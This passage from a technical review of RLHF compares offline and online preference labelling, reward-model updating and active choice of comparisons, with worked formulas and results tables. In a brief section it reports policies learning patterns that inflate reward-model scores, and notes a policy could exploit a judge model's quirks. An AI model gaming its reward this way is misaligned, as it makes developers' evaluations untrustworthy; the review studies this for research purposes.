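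None of these explanations accounts for the gap in general, although variety matters in some cases. Offline training did improve when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. Pairs with one response from the starting policy and one from a partly trained policy worked better than pairs from a partly trained and a fully trained policy. Including the starting policy's responses let the offline policy learn from responses close to its own, at least at first.

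These results suggest that how often the policy generates new responses can be decided separately from how often people label them. A preference model can score new responses at any time, so the policy can generate them continuously without adding to the raters' work. But the preference models became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the labelled data. New human labels can correct this if they are collected often enough to keep the preference model reliable, which may be much less often than new responses are needed.

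Tang and colleagues did not measure how often new labels are needed, since they never added labels during training. The models in the 2024 study were also small by current standards. Asghari and colleagues tested the question more directly by varying when a simulated rater gives labels.

### The case for offline data

Offline training is easier to organise and takes less computation. A method such as DPO needs neither a reward model nor new responses during training.

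A fixed dataset is also easier to check. Before training starts, the developer can look for careless raters, send doubtful pairs back for a second opinion and remove bad batches. In online labelling, a mistake can influence the policy within hours, and the changed policy determines what raters see next, so removing the label later does not undo its effects.

A fixed dataset can also be reused across many experiments. Tang and colleagues could compare methods fairly because every run began with the same labels. If each policy had produced its own comparisons for human raters, each run would have needed new labels, and differences between raters could have affected the results.

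These advantages are greatest when the labelled responses resemble those the policy will generate. Collecting offline data from the starting policy is therefore a reasonable compromise for a team that can run only one round of labelling. With several rounds, the distinction between offline and online methods matters less because, as Tang and colleagues point out, an offline method that keeps receiving new data is effectively online.

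### Training on slightly old responses

Online training is slow partly because its stages run one after another. The policy generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the policy updates before generating the next batch.

*Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* separates generating responses from learning so that both can run at once. While the policy learns from one batch, an earlier copy of it generates the next. If each stage takes ten minutes on its own hardware, a new batch is ready every ten minutes instead of every twenty. The responses are slightly off-policy because they come from an older version of the policy than the one learning from them.

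Using this method, the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as a chatbot in half the time, and its final performance matched that of ordinary online training. Of the losses they tried, an online version of DPO was the most robust to older responses, and larger policies were also more robust. Further savings in computing power reduced performance, so there is a limit to how old developers can let the responses become. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that shuffling is harmful only when it is heavy.

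A reward model gives the feedback in these experiments, so the method saves computing time but no human labels. It can shorten the wait between rounds of human labelling, but it doesn't speed up the raters' work.

### Updating the reward model in one pass

Frequent labelling also means frequent reward-model training. The usual approach is to retrain on all the labels collected so far. With 14 equal batches, training would process 1 batch in the first round, 2 in the second and so on, for a total of 105 batches. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, propose a method that processes each label once and then discards it, which would reduce the total to 14.

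Their reward model scores a response by multiplying features from a language model by a set of weights θ. For a pair A and B, let z be the difference between their features and p the predicted chance that the rater prefers A. Let y be 1 if the rater chooses A and 0 otherwise. The update is

θ ← θ − η H⁻¹ (p − y) z

where η is a step size and H is a matrix that summarises the labels so far:

H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ

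Here λ is a constant and I is the identity matrix. The method also multiplies the newest label's term in H by η. If the update takes the weights outside a set range, the method moves them back to the nearest allowed values.

The sum in H is the Fisher information from all the labels so far. H is large in directions that earlier labels covered well, so a new label changes the weights only a little there, and more in directions they hardly covered. For example, with a single feature, z = 1, η = λ = 1 and p = 0.5, a first label for A raises the weight by 0.4. After 100 labels with the same p and z, another label for A would raise it by only about 0.02. The old labels still influence the update through H, so the method doesn't need to store them.

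Li and colleagues prove that if the learner can choose its comparisons, the final policy's shortfall is at most on the order of d√(κ/T), where d is the number of features, T is now the number of labels, and κ is the factor that grows exponentially with the reward range. An earlier method that retrains on all the data has the same guarantee.

They tested the method on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using 6,400 labels from a public preference dataset. The results are averages over five runs:

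| Choice of comparisons | Update method | Reward-model accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Retrain on all labels | 69.5% | 81 minutes |
| Random | One pass | 69.0% | 24 minutes |
| Most uncertain | Retrain on all labels | 69.8% | 83 minutes |
| Most uncertain | One pass | 70.4% | 25 minutes |

One-pass updating took about 70% less time. It was 0.5 points less accurate with random comparisons and 0.6 points more accurate with uncertain ones. Both differences are close to the variation between runs, which was 0.3 to 0.6 points. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, the conference version of the work, extends the experiments to a second model, Qwen2.5-7B.

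The mathematics assumes that the features stay fixed and only the final weights change. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the features may change during training, in which case H would summarise old labels in terms of features that no longer exist. Discarding labels also makes mistakes hard to correct. A buyer who finds that the first two weekly batches are unreliable can't simply remove their influence from θ and H, so it would be sensible to keep the labels anyway.

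Saving an hour of training makes little difference to a developer that receives labels once a week. The method is more useful when labels arrive continuously, for example from users of a released chatbot, because retraining on a growing dataset after every few answers would become impractical.

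## Which comparisons are worth asking for?

At each labelling session, the system has far more pairs of clips than a rater can judge. Christiano and colleagues drew ten candidate pairs for every pair they showed to a rater. Ideally, the rater would see the pairs whose answers would improve the policy most. Nobody can calculate that improvement directly, so researchers rank the candidates by simpler measures of uncertainty. The results have been mixed, partly because an answer can improve the reward model a lot without helping the policy.

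### The ideal question

The ideal measure is the expected value of information, which is how much better the policy would become, on average, if the rater answered the question. Let V(D) be the performance we expect from a policy trained on the labels D, and let P(A) and P(B) be the chances that the rater prefers A or B. The value of asking about the pair is then

P(A) V(D + "A is better") + P(B) V(D + "B is better") − V(D)

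Suppose a Pong player can either attack or play endless rallies. Rallies earn 0 points per minute, while attacking is equally likely to earn 2 or −1. Without more information, the player should attack, for an expected 0.5 points per minute. If a reliable rater compares the two styles first, the player can attack if attacking earns 2 and rally if it earns −1, for an average of 1. The comparison therefore raises the player's expected score by 0.5 points per minute.

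Suppose the rater instead compares two ways of missing the ball. The answer may be just as hard to predict, but the player will try not to miss whatever the answer is, so the question is worth nothing.

Calculating this value for a real system would require training a reward model and a policy for each possible answer to each candidate pair. With 5,500 labels and ten candidates per label, an Atari game would need 110,000 training runs. At about a day per run, this would take about 300 years on one machine. Even one-minute updates would take 76 days in total. The value is also hard to calculate because, as Lee and colleagues point out, it depends on every trajectory that the updated policy might produce.

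### Four substitutes

The usual substitutes measure how uncertain the reward model is, which requires no policy training. Suppose there are K reward models, and model k predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability p_k. Let p̄ be the average of these predictions, and let H(p) be the entropy of a two-way answer in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The four measures are

ensemble disagreement = (1/K) Σ (p_k − p̄)²

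predictive entropy = H(p̄)

mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

volume removal = min(p̄, 1 − p̄)

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons by ensemble disagreement, which they measured as the variance of predictions across three reward models. They trained each model on a random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so that the models would differ. They then showed raters the pairs with the highest variance.

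Predictive entropy measures how unpredictable the answer is. It is highest when the average prediction is 50%. Lee and colleagues also tested this measure and used it by default in PEBBLE.

Mutual information measures how much we can expect to learn from a rater's answer about which reward model is right. It is the unpredictability of the answer minus the unpredictability that would remain if we knew the right model. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) describes a widely used version called BALD. The same measure can also help identify whose preferences a system is learning. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) uses it to choose questions on which users differ, so that a few answers reveal what a new user wants.

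Volume removal gives each candidate reward model equal weight, with the weights summing to 1. Each answer multiplies a candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that answer. If the rater picks A, the total weight falls to p̄, the candidates' average probability for A, so the answer removes 1 − p̄. If the rater picks B, the answer removes p̄. The rule chooses the pair for which the smaller of these two amounts is largest. With only two possible answers, this ranks pairs in the same order as predictive entropy, since both measures rise as p̄ approaches 0.5.

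Three pairs show how the measures can disagree:

| Pair | Predictions of three models | Disagreement | Entropy | Mutual information | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True tie | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Unknown | 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Obvious | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.01 |

The tie scores highest on entropy and volume removal, but all three models give each answer a probability of 0.5, so neither answer would be evidence for one model over another. The unknown pair scores highest on disagreement and mutual information, and an answer of B there would be strong evidence against the first two models. If raters never made mistakes, every p_k would be 0 or 1, and mutual information would equal entropy.

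Choosing comparisons by model disagreement can also miss errors, because models trained on the same labels can make the same mistake. If no label covers a certain gait and all three models happen to score it the same way, the variance is zero and the rule never selects it for comparison.

### Results in 2017 and in PEBBLE

In simulated tests, Christiano and colleagues compared their disagreement rule with choosing comparisons at random. They called the rule a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse on some tasks.

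Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE ten times per condition to compare random choice with two uncertainty measures, disagreement and entropy. Both measures did better than random choice on Quadruped-walk, but not on the Walker and Cheetah tasks. On the robot-arm tasks, they made little difference for the two simplest (closing a drawer and opening a window) and generally did better than random choice on the others.

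This suggests that choosing comparisons carefully helps more on harder tasks, although the tasks also differed in session size. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE collected 140 per session on Walker and Cheetah but only 70 on Quadruped. A large session can waste more labels because the most uncertain pairs may all be uncertain for the same reason. If the reward models' predictions differ on one unusual fall, the top 140 pairs may include many clips of similar falls, even though a few labels would be enough to resolve the difference.

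### Questions about behaviour the policy no longer produces

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer another explanation. The usual measures favour pairs that will improve the reward model overall, but the policy needs accurate scores for the behaviour it is currently learning. In their example, a robot that needs help picking up blocks gets feedback about not harming people, which is correct and may matter later but doesn't help it grasp a block.

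They first tested this idea on a simple navigation task. A point starts at (1, 1) in a square and has to reach (10, 10) in as few steps as possible. It can move up to one unit along each axis per step, so the best route takes nine steps. They trained PEBBLE with three ways of choosing pairs: at random, by ensemble disagreement, and from recent behaviour only. A simulated rater gave eight labels in all, one per session, and each clip was five steps long. All three methods chose the first pair at random.

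When the researchers plotted the chosen clips on a map, those from the first two rules typically lay outside the region that the current policy visited. Choosing from recent behaviour led to much better performance. The resulting reward model penalised detours more strictly, though it did not match the true reward, which was the negative distance to the goal.

Eight labels on a toy problem are limited evidence, so Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run. They found that the current policy was unlikely to take the actions shown in the clips PEBBLE usually chose, and much more likely to take those in recent clips. Changing only the choice of pairs improved performance considerably on all three tasks.

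This explanation fits PEBBLE better than it fits the 2017 results. PEBBLE can choose clips from stored experience, whereas Christiano and colleagues took them from the policy's latest behaviour. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch does not arise in such on-policy methods. Something else must have made the disagreement rule harmful in 2017, perhaps a poor uncertainty estimate from only three models.

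### Keeping labels and training close to the policy

Hu and colleagues' method, QPA (query-policy alignment), draws pairs at random from the most recent trajectories, using the latest 10 on most tasks. PEBBLE's standard implementation keeps 100, so the change amounts to a smaller store. An episode of Walker-walk lasts about 1,000 steps and the labelling sessions were 20,000 steps apart, so all 10 trajectories come from the second half of the interval between sessions. QPA needs only one reward model, which saves computation.

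Recent stored trajectories are a compromise. Running the current policy just to produce clips would match its behaviour even more closely, but would require extra interaction with the environment.

The second part of the method is hybrid replay. PEBBLE normally trains its value network on steps drawn evenly from the whole replay buffer. QPA draws half the steps from the whole buffer and half from the recent trajectories, so the value network trains more often where the reward model has fresh labels. In tests on locomotion tasks, performance fell when all the steps came from the whole buffer and changed little when 80% came from recent trajectories. QPA returns to ordinary replay once labelling ends.

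An error bound in the appendix explains why both parts matter. Let d be the current policy's visitation distribution, Q the true value of its actions, and Q̂ the value network's estimate. Suppose that, on average over d, the reward model is wrong by at most ε per step, and the value network is wrong by at most α about the total learned reward. Then

average of |Q − Q̂| over d ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that each step's reward has relative to the step before. The proof splits the error in two. The value network's own error contributes α. The reward model's error contributes ε at the first step, γε at the next, γ²ε at the one after, and so on, which adds up to ε/(1 − γ). The experiments used γ = 0.99, so reward errors count 100 times. If ε is 0.01 and α is 0.5, the estimated value is off by at most 1.5 on average.

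Choosing recent pairs is meant to lower ε, and hybrid replay to lower α. The bound does not include errors on behaviour outside d. The proof assumes that the distribution of situations stays the same from one step to the next, which is roughly true of a robot walking steadily but not of one reaching for a door.

### Results on nine tasks

Hu and colleagues compared their method with PEBBLE and SURF on six locomotion and three robot-arm tasks. SURF extends PEBBLE by adding automatic labels where the reward model is already confident. PEBBLE and SURF chose pairs by ensemble disagreement, and all methods received the same number of simulated labels. The table gives average scores for locomotion and success rates for the arm tasks, over five runs:

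| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker-run | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped-run | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Door-unlock | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
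| Drawer-open | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Door-open | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA had the highest average of the three label-trained methods on every task and in six further tests with different numbers of labels. On Walker-walk, it averaged 672 with 60 labels, while PEBBLE averaged 571 with 150.

Results varied a lot between runs, so some of these differences are much more convincing than others. The gain over PEBBLE on Walker-walk is 414 points, with a standard error of about 94. On Drawer-open, the gain is 7 percentage points with a standard error of about 27, which is consistent with no difference. Choosing comparisons better also has limits. On Humanoid-stand, with 5,000 labels instead of 10,000, QPA averaged only 79, compared with 28 for PEBBLE and 45 for SURF.

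QPA also gets more training data from each label by cutting 20 pairs of shorter clips from every labelled pair and giving them the same label. The table therefore does not isolate the effect of the choice of comparisons. When the researchers added the parts one at a time, choosing recent pairs helped by itself, but the full result also required hybrid replay. The extra clips usually helped.

The researchers also labelled 100 pairs themselves on Cheetah-run, and QPA again did better than PEBBLE. They could skip pairs that were hard to judge, and these did not count towards the 100, so the labelling took more work than judging 100 pairs.

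### Could this miss better behaviour?

Hu and colleagues found that performance on the locomotion tasks fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the pairs from the whole replay buffer. They were testing the concern that raters who see only the policy's current behaviour may never get to reward something better. They argue that old data contains high-reward clips only by chance, so searching it wastes labels that could help the current policy improve.

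They also distinguish between exploring through the policy's actions and exploring through the questions put to the rater. The reinforcement learning algorithm they use, soft actor-critic (SAC), rewards the policy for varying its actions, so the policy keeps trying new behaviour even though the rater sees only recent clips. Performance got worse when they removed this reward.

The reply works well for walking and running, where the policy can improve in small steps because each slightly faster or steadier gait is better than the last. It works less well when good behaviour is far from current behaviour. Once a Pong policy has settled into endless rallies, an old clip of a lucky point could teach the reward model that scoring is better than rallying, but QPA would no longer show that clip to the rater. Slightly varying the policy's actions might or might not produce another such point.

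The test with older pairs shows that asking raters to compare past behaviour is wasteful, but it too leaves open whether comparing behaviour more advanced than the current policy's would help. The replay buffer contains only what earlier versions of the policy did, most of it worse than current behaviour on these tasks.

The number of recent trajectories stored also matters. On Quadruped-run, keeping 50 trajectories instead of 10 removed the improvement. Keeping only 5 did not always help, and Hu and colleagues suggest that clips from such a small store may be too similar to be informative. They kept 30 or 60 trajectories for the three arm tasks, which may mean that having more to choose from is useful when progress is less steady.

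A system can also divide its questions between refining the ranking near the top and reducing uncertainty. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) compares the current best item with a rival. For the first aim, higher-scoring items are more likely to be chosen as the rival. For the second, the rival is the item whose chance of beating the current best is most uncertain.

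### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

Hu and colleagues always use the full number of labels. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, instead make each query optional. In each round, the system runs its current policy and the previous one once each, then determines whether to ask a rater to compare the two trajectories. Using two different policies avoids the nearly identical pairs that a single, settled policy would produce.

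In their first algorithm, the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Let x be the difference between the two trajectories' features. The algorithm summarises its uncertainty about the weights as a normal distribution with covariance σ²M⁻¹, where

M = λI + Σ x xᵀ

The sum runs over all the pairs that raters have labelled so far, I is the identity matrix, and λ and σ are constants. The system imagines drawing two sets of weights, θ₀ and θ₁, from this distribution, and calculates how much they would disagree on average about the score gap:

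u = E|xᵀ(θ₀ − θ₁)| = (2σ/√π) √(xᵀM⁻¹x)

The system asks the rater only if u exceeds a threshold c. With a single feature and x = λ = σ = 1, u is 1.13/√(1 + n) after n labels. If c is 0.2, the system asks 31 questions of this kind and then stops. If c is 0.1, it asks 127. When a pair differs in a feature that earlier labels did not cover, u rises again and the system starts asking again.

Halving the threshold therefore takes about four times as many labels. Wu and Sun's theorem shows the same trade-off. Over T rounds, with c = T^(−β) and β at most 1/2, the total shortfall in reward grows as T^(1−β) and the number of labels as T^(2β). Ignoring constants, 10,000 rounds with β = 1/4 take 100 labels and leave an average shortfall of 0.1 per round. With β = 1/2, the system requests a label in every round and the average shortfall is 0.01. Wu and Sun cite an earlier proof by Sekhari and colleagues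 that no algorithm can improve on these growth rates in the worst case.

The theorem's constants make it a poor guide to how many labels are needed in practice. The full limit on labels is of order d⁴(κ + B²)²/c², where B limits the size of the weights and κ grows exponentially with the largest reward gap. For a five-step task with d = 10 features, B = 1 and c = 0.1, the limit is about 23 billion labels. The proof also assumes that the environment's response to actions is linear in the same features.

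A second algorithm drops the linear assumptions. It samples reward models from a distribution over plausible ones and asks the rater for a comparison when they disagree about the score gap. Ensemble disagreement, an older rule, is similar but compares predicted probabilities instead. Suppose one model puts the gap at 5 and another at 10. Both predict the same preference with probability close to 1, so the rater's answer would do little to show which model is right, but Wu and Sun's rule may still ask for it.

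Selective sampling, which *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) adapts to language-model preferences, skips comparisons whose answer is already clear. It requests a label only if the lower end of the confidence range for the gap between the two responses' scores is below a small threshold, such as 0.1. If the gap is estimated at 5, give or take 1, the lower end is 4, so the comparison is skipped.

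### Choosing a whole batch

Asking one question at a time is impractical if people have to wait for the system between answers. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) collect many pairs and then choose a batch for raters to label in parallel. They choose the batch using D-optimal design, a statistical method for planning experiments.

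Their method uses the same kind of matrix M as Wu and Sun's. The larger the determinant of M, the smaller the region of reward weights that remain plausible. Adding a pair with feature difference x changes the determinant to

det(M + x xᵀ) = det(M) × (1 + xᵀM⁻¹x)

The method repeatedly adds the pair that increases the determinant most, updating M each time. A pair loses value once a similar one is in the batch, so the method avoids the repetition that can happen when a system takes the top pairs from a ranking.

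Suppose there are two features, M starts as the identity matrix, and the system has collected ten pairs. One has the feature difference (2, 0), one has (0, 2), and eight have (0.5, 0). Labelling all ten would raise the determinant of M from 1 to 35. The method might first choose (2, 0), which raises the determinant to 5. Choosing that pair again would raise it only to 9, so the method chooses (0, 2), which raises it to 25. A second label for (2, 0) raises it to 45, which exceeds 35, so the method stops after three labels instead of ten.

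The example also shows a weakness. The third label repeats an earlier question, but the mathematics treats the new answer as independent evidence. A rater who remembers the first answer, or would always give the same one, adds little by repeating it. Asking a second rater would be more useful.

The system starts a new batch only when the pairs it has collected would multiply the determinant by a set factor, 1 + C, so the number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. With 10 features, C = 1, λ close to 1 and trajectory features of length at most 1, 10,000 rounds need at most about 100 batches. Batching and selection increase the proven limit on the total shortfall by only a constant factor. In the worst case, though, the number of labels must still grow in proportion to the number of rounds to keep the shortfall growing at the lowest possible rate.

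Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart balancing a pole, using ten runs and a simulated rater. It performed best of their three variants and used far fewer labels than the variants that asked about every pair. The task is simple, and they acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method on harder tasks or with human feedback.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use D-optimal design to choose comparisons that help estimate every weight in the reward. They draw the candidate pairs from policies that do well under the current reward estimate or a plausible variation of it. The comparisons therefore stay fairly close to what the system is learning, even though estimating every weight resembles the approach that Hu and colleagues criticise. Hu and colleagues also restrict which behaviour is eligible, but they then pick pairs at random, while Schlaginhaufen and colleagues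 choose carefully among the eligible pairs.

Their determinant does not account for how predictable each answer is, so it can favour pairs with very different features even when the better option is obvious. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* describes a version that gives such pairs less weight by multiplying each x xᵀ by the Fisher information factor, p(1 − p). For language models, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) questions whether active choice brings consistent gains when the policy's own responses already provide good candidates.

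### Choosing pairs that look different

Recent work on robot control puts more emphasis on whether the two clips differ visibly, which also affects how easily people can compare them. *SENIOR* (2025) selects clips for robot-arm tasks by how distinct their motion is, and combines this with exploration guided by the learned preferences. It reports faster learning than other methods, and better results for the same number of labels, on both simulated and real arms.

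*PB²* (2025) trains a population of policies instead of one, to explore a wider range of behaviour that people might prefer. This addresses the objection to QPA more directly than drawing on old data does, because several current policies can try different approaches at once. The paper's experiments use PEBBLE and QPA as baselines, and include locomotion tasks and navigation tasks with only 4 to 20 labels.

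The simulated rater in these experiments answers at random when the true returns R₁ and R₂ of the two clips are too close:

|R₁ − R₂| < ε × max(R₁, R₂)

Here ε is a chosen tolerance. If it is 0.1, the rater labels clips worth 95 and 100 at random but labels clips worth 80 and 100 correctly. This rater is a harder test for rules that choose only from recent behaviour, because a slowly changing policy produces many pairs within the tolerance.

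## How many fewer labels can language models be trained with?

How many labels can be saved depends partly on how much language models improve with more of them. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found that extra data brought only small gains. They trained the 9-billion-parameter model GLM4-9B on more than 200,000 prompts. Its reward rose steadily, but its scores on most reasoning tests improved quickly at first and then barely changed.

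Hou and colleagues got this result by adding prompts but no human judgements. The policy wrote new responses, and a reward model trained beforehand scored them, so the extra data contained no new information about what people prefer. Asghari and colleagues nevertheless cite the result as a sign that more preference data makes little difference.

Hou and colleagues' reward model kept improving as they trained it on more data, up to 11,000 maths questions with up to 40 solutions each. To test it, they had a language model write up to 64 solutions to each test question and took the one the reward model scored highest. For the same amount of data, adding questions helped more than adding solutions per question. The labels record whether a solution is correct, so these results are only indirect evidence about human preferences.

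*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem at ByteDance. Adding 5 million prompts to the original million brought no improvement, and test scores fell after about 3,500 training steps. The reward model rated responses to about 90% of the new prompts above a reference answer. The researchers read the high-scoring responses and found that many were worse than the reference and contained learned patterns that inflated the score.

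They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, and trained on coding and maths first, where a program or a known answer can check the response. Together, these changes worked better than the original million prompts alone. Both studies suggest that the limit is the reward model, which stays the same while the policy changes.

### Four ways to use 200,000 labels

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what happens when the reward model keeps learning. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through supervised fine-tuning. Their 200,000 training prompts came from an internal collection on subjects such as writing, coding and science. A simulated rater made one comparison per prompt, in batches of 64, so a full run had 3,125 batches.

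They compared four methods:

| Method | Who writes the compared responses | When the models learn | Which pair the rater sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Once, after all the labels | Two random responses |
| Periodic | The policy from the previous round | Retrained from the start every 400 batches | Two random responses |
| Online | The current policy | After every batch | Two random responses out of 16 |
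| Online with uncertainty-guided choice | The current policy | After every batch | The pair out of 16 with the most uncertain outcome |

They had the simulated rater compare each policy with the starting model on 1,000 held-out prompts and measured the policy's win rate. All three alternatives did much better than the offline method, and uncertainty-guided choice did best. It matched offline training on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000.

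### The constant that prevents collapse

After each batch of answers, the online method updates the reward model and then the policy. The policy learns from the pair the rater saw and from the responses the reward model scored highest and lowest out of the 16. It then trains on another 64 prompts in the same way, using only the reward model's scores.

For a response A paired with B, the strength of the update depends on

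signal = P(A over B) − 1/2 + ε

where P is the reward model's prediction and ε is a small positive constant. A positive signal makes the policy more likely to write A, and a negative one makes it less likely. The method uses every pair in both orders. If P(A over B) is 0.7 and ε is zero, the signals are +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. If ε is 0.01, they become +0.21 and −0.19.

Without the constant, online training improved the policy for a while, then the policy's performance collapsed. Going back to an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but led to a lower final win rate. Adding the constant kept training stable at the full learning rate.

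Asghari and colleagues do not explain why such a small change works. One possible reason is that making one response less likely makes others more likely, and those may be worse than either response in the pair. Tang and colleagues saw offline training make both the preferred and the rejected responses less likely. The constant counteracts this by slightly favouring whatever the policy already writes. Since the method samples each token from the five most likely ones, the constant also discourages the policy from drifting towards unlikely text.

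The method still needs a reward model. When the researchers trained the policy directly on the rater's answers, their best result was somewhat better than offline training's but well below the online method's.

### Choosing one pair out of 120

Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs. To choose among these pairs, Asghari and colleagues added 100 heads to the reward model, small networks that each turn the language model's internal representation of a response into a score. The heads share the rest of the model, so together they add less than 5% to its size.

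Each of the 100 heads combines a network with fixed random weights and another that learns from the labels. The second network learns to compensate for the first on responses like the labelled ones. On unfamiliar responses, the differences between the fixed networks remain, so the heads disagree. This design makes it less likely that all the heads make the same mistake.

The system shows the rater the pair on which the predictions of the ensemble's 100 heads differ most. Christiano and colleagues used the same rule with three reward models.

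One prompt asks whether the sentiment of a passage about getting water from vegetables is positive or negative. The heads disagreed least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which are the same answer in different words. They disagreed most about "positive" and "Neutral.", where the rater's choice shows which answer is right. Choosing pairs at random wastes some labels on pairs like the first.

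### Online updating or better pairs?

The tenfold saving comes from combining online updating with uncertainty-guided choice. Asghari and colleagues give no separate figure for either, but their curves show that both help. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter that discusses the paper, notes that periodic and ordinary online training narrow the gap but do not close it.

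The comparison between the two online methods is better controlled, because they update the policy in the same way and differ only in how they choose pairs and how their heads are designed. The researchers report that the more complex head did not help the other methods, so the difference in win rate probably comes from the choice of pairs.

The online and offline methods differ in several ways. Besides using fresh responses, the online method includes the constant ε, learns from the best and worst of 16 responses, and trains on extra prompts between batches. The offline method learns from random pairs without the constant. Some of the online method's advantage may therefore come from better use of the reward model, which might also help a team that collects its labels in advance.

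The result at 20,000 labels also doesn't test periodic training, because a round of 400 batches contains 25,600 labels. At 20,000, the periodic method has not yet updated its policy and is still identical to the offline one. Shorter rounds improve periodic training, according to Asghari and colleagues, but retraining both models each round soon takes too much computation.

Online training has practical drawbacks of its own. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, compared with 14 for Llama 2, and the policy changes after each round. For every 64 labels, the online method also generates 16 responses to each of 128 prompts, or 32 responses per label, so it saves human work partly by using more computing power.

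### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues project that their method would need only a million labels to match offline training on a billion. They did not run either experiment. Instead, they fitted a curve to the win rate after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

Each method has its own values of a and b. When n equals a, the win rate is 50%, so the trained model is no better than the starting model. As n grows, the win rate approaches 100%, and b determines how fast. If b is 0.2, for example, using ten times as many labels reduces the chance of losing a comparison by 37%.

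Let n₁, a₁ and b₁ refer to the uncertainty-guided method and n₂, a₂ and b₂ to the offline one. Their win rates are equal when

(n₂/a₂)^(−b₂) = (n₁/a₁)^(−b₁)

Solving for n₂ and dividing by n₁ gives the saving in labels:

n₂/n₁ = (a₂/a₁) × (n₁/a₁)^(b₁/b₂ − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, the saving is a₂/a₁ however many labels there are. If b₁ is larger, the saving grows with n₁.

The paper does not give the fitted values, but the two reported gains imply a ratio between the exponents. Between 20,000 and a million labels, the number of labels grows by a factor of 50 and the gain by a factor of about 100. Since 50^1.18 is about 100, b₁ must be about 2.18 times b₂. The gains in between would then be:

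| Labels with uncertainty-guided choice | Gain | Offline labels for the same win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | about 10 | 200,000 |
| 100,000 | about 67 | 6.7 million |
| 200,000 | about 150 | 30 million |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,000 | 1 billion |

Offline results support only the first row. The offline experiments stopped at 200,000 labels, so the last row extends their curve to 5,000 times as many. Small errors in the exponents then have large effects on the gain. If the gain at 20,000 labels is still 10, the gain at a million labels falls to about 230 if b₁ is only 1.8 times b₂, and rises to about 2,400 if b₁ is 2.4 times b₂.

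The shape of the curve is also an assumption. A win rate of 100% is impossible if the starting model already gives the best possible answer to some prompts, because the policy can at best tie on those prompts. If this is true of 10% of prompts, the win rate cannot exceed 95%. Both curves would have to flatten, and the gain could be smaller or larger than projected. If offline training levelled off first, it could not catch up with any number of labels.

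### One model as both rater and judge

The simulated rater, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, both answers the comparisons during training and judges the final responses, so if it has an odd preference, such as one for a certain layout, a policy that learns this preference gets a higher win rate. A method that learns more from each label may also pick up such preferences faster. The paper reports no test in which people judged the responses.

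The simulator also chooses between responses with exactly the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learner assumes. Real raters follow the formula less closely, so the saving in labels could be smaller with them.

The experiment would be hard to repeat. Asghari and colleagues write that they did not intend to provide "sufficient detail to reproduce our results". They omit the values of ε, a, b and the learning rates, do not state how many runs each curve represents, and took their prompts from an internal collection. No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. According to the newsletter, the gain within this simulator is solid, but the thousandfold figure calls for more caution because it is an extrapolation and the whole study depends on one simulator.

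### An earlier tenfold saving

Asghari and colleagues say that earlier active methods reduced the number of labels by a factor of 2 to 5. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), which they discuss and several of them co-wrote, reports a larger gain. The researchers kept the language model fixed and trained only the reward model. Gemini Nano, a small language model, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and the system picked two for a simulated rater to compare. It did this in batches of 32 prompts. In the final test, the system gave whichever of 100 responses the reward model scored highest.

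The best rule was double Thompson sampling. The system picks one of ten reward heads at random and takes the response that head scores highest. It then picks heads at random until one gives a different response the highest score, and asks the rater to compare the two. Both responses therefore have some chance of being the best. This rule needed about a tenth as many labels to match the win rate that random pairs reached with 30,000.

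This is better evidence for the value of choosing pairs than the 2026 result, because the language model was fixed and online policy updates could not contribute. The results are averages over five runs. However, the simulator again provided both the answers to the questions and the scores for the outcome.

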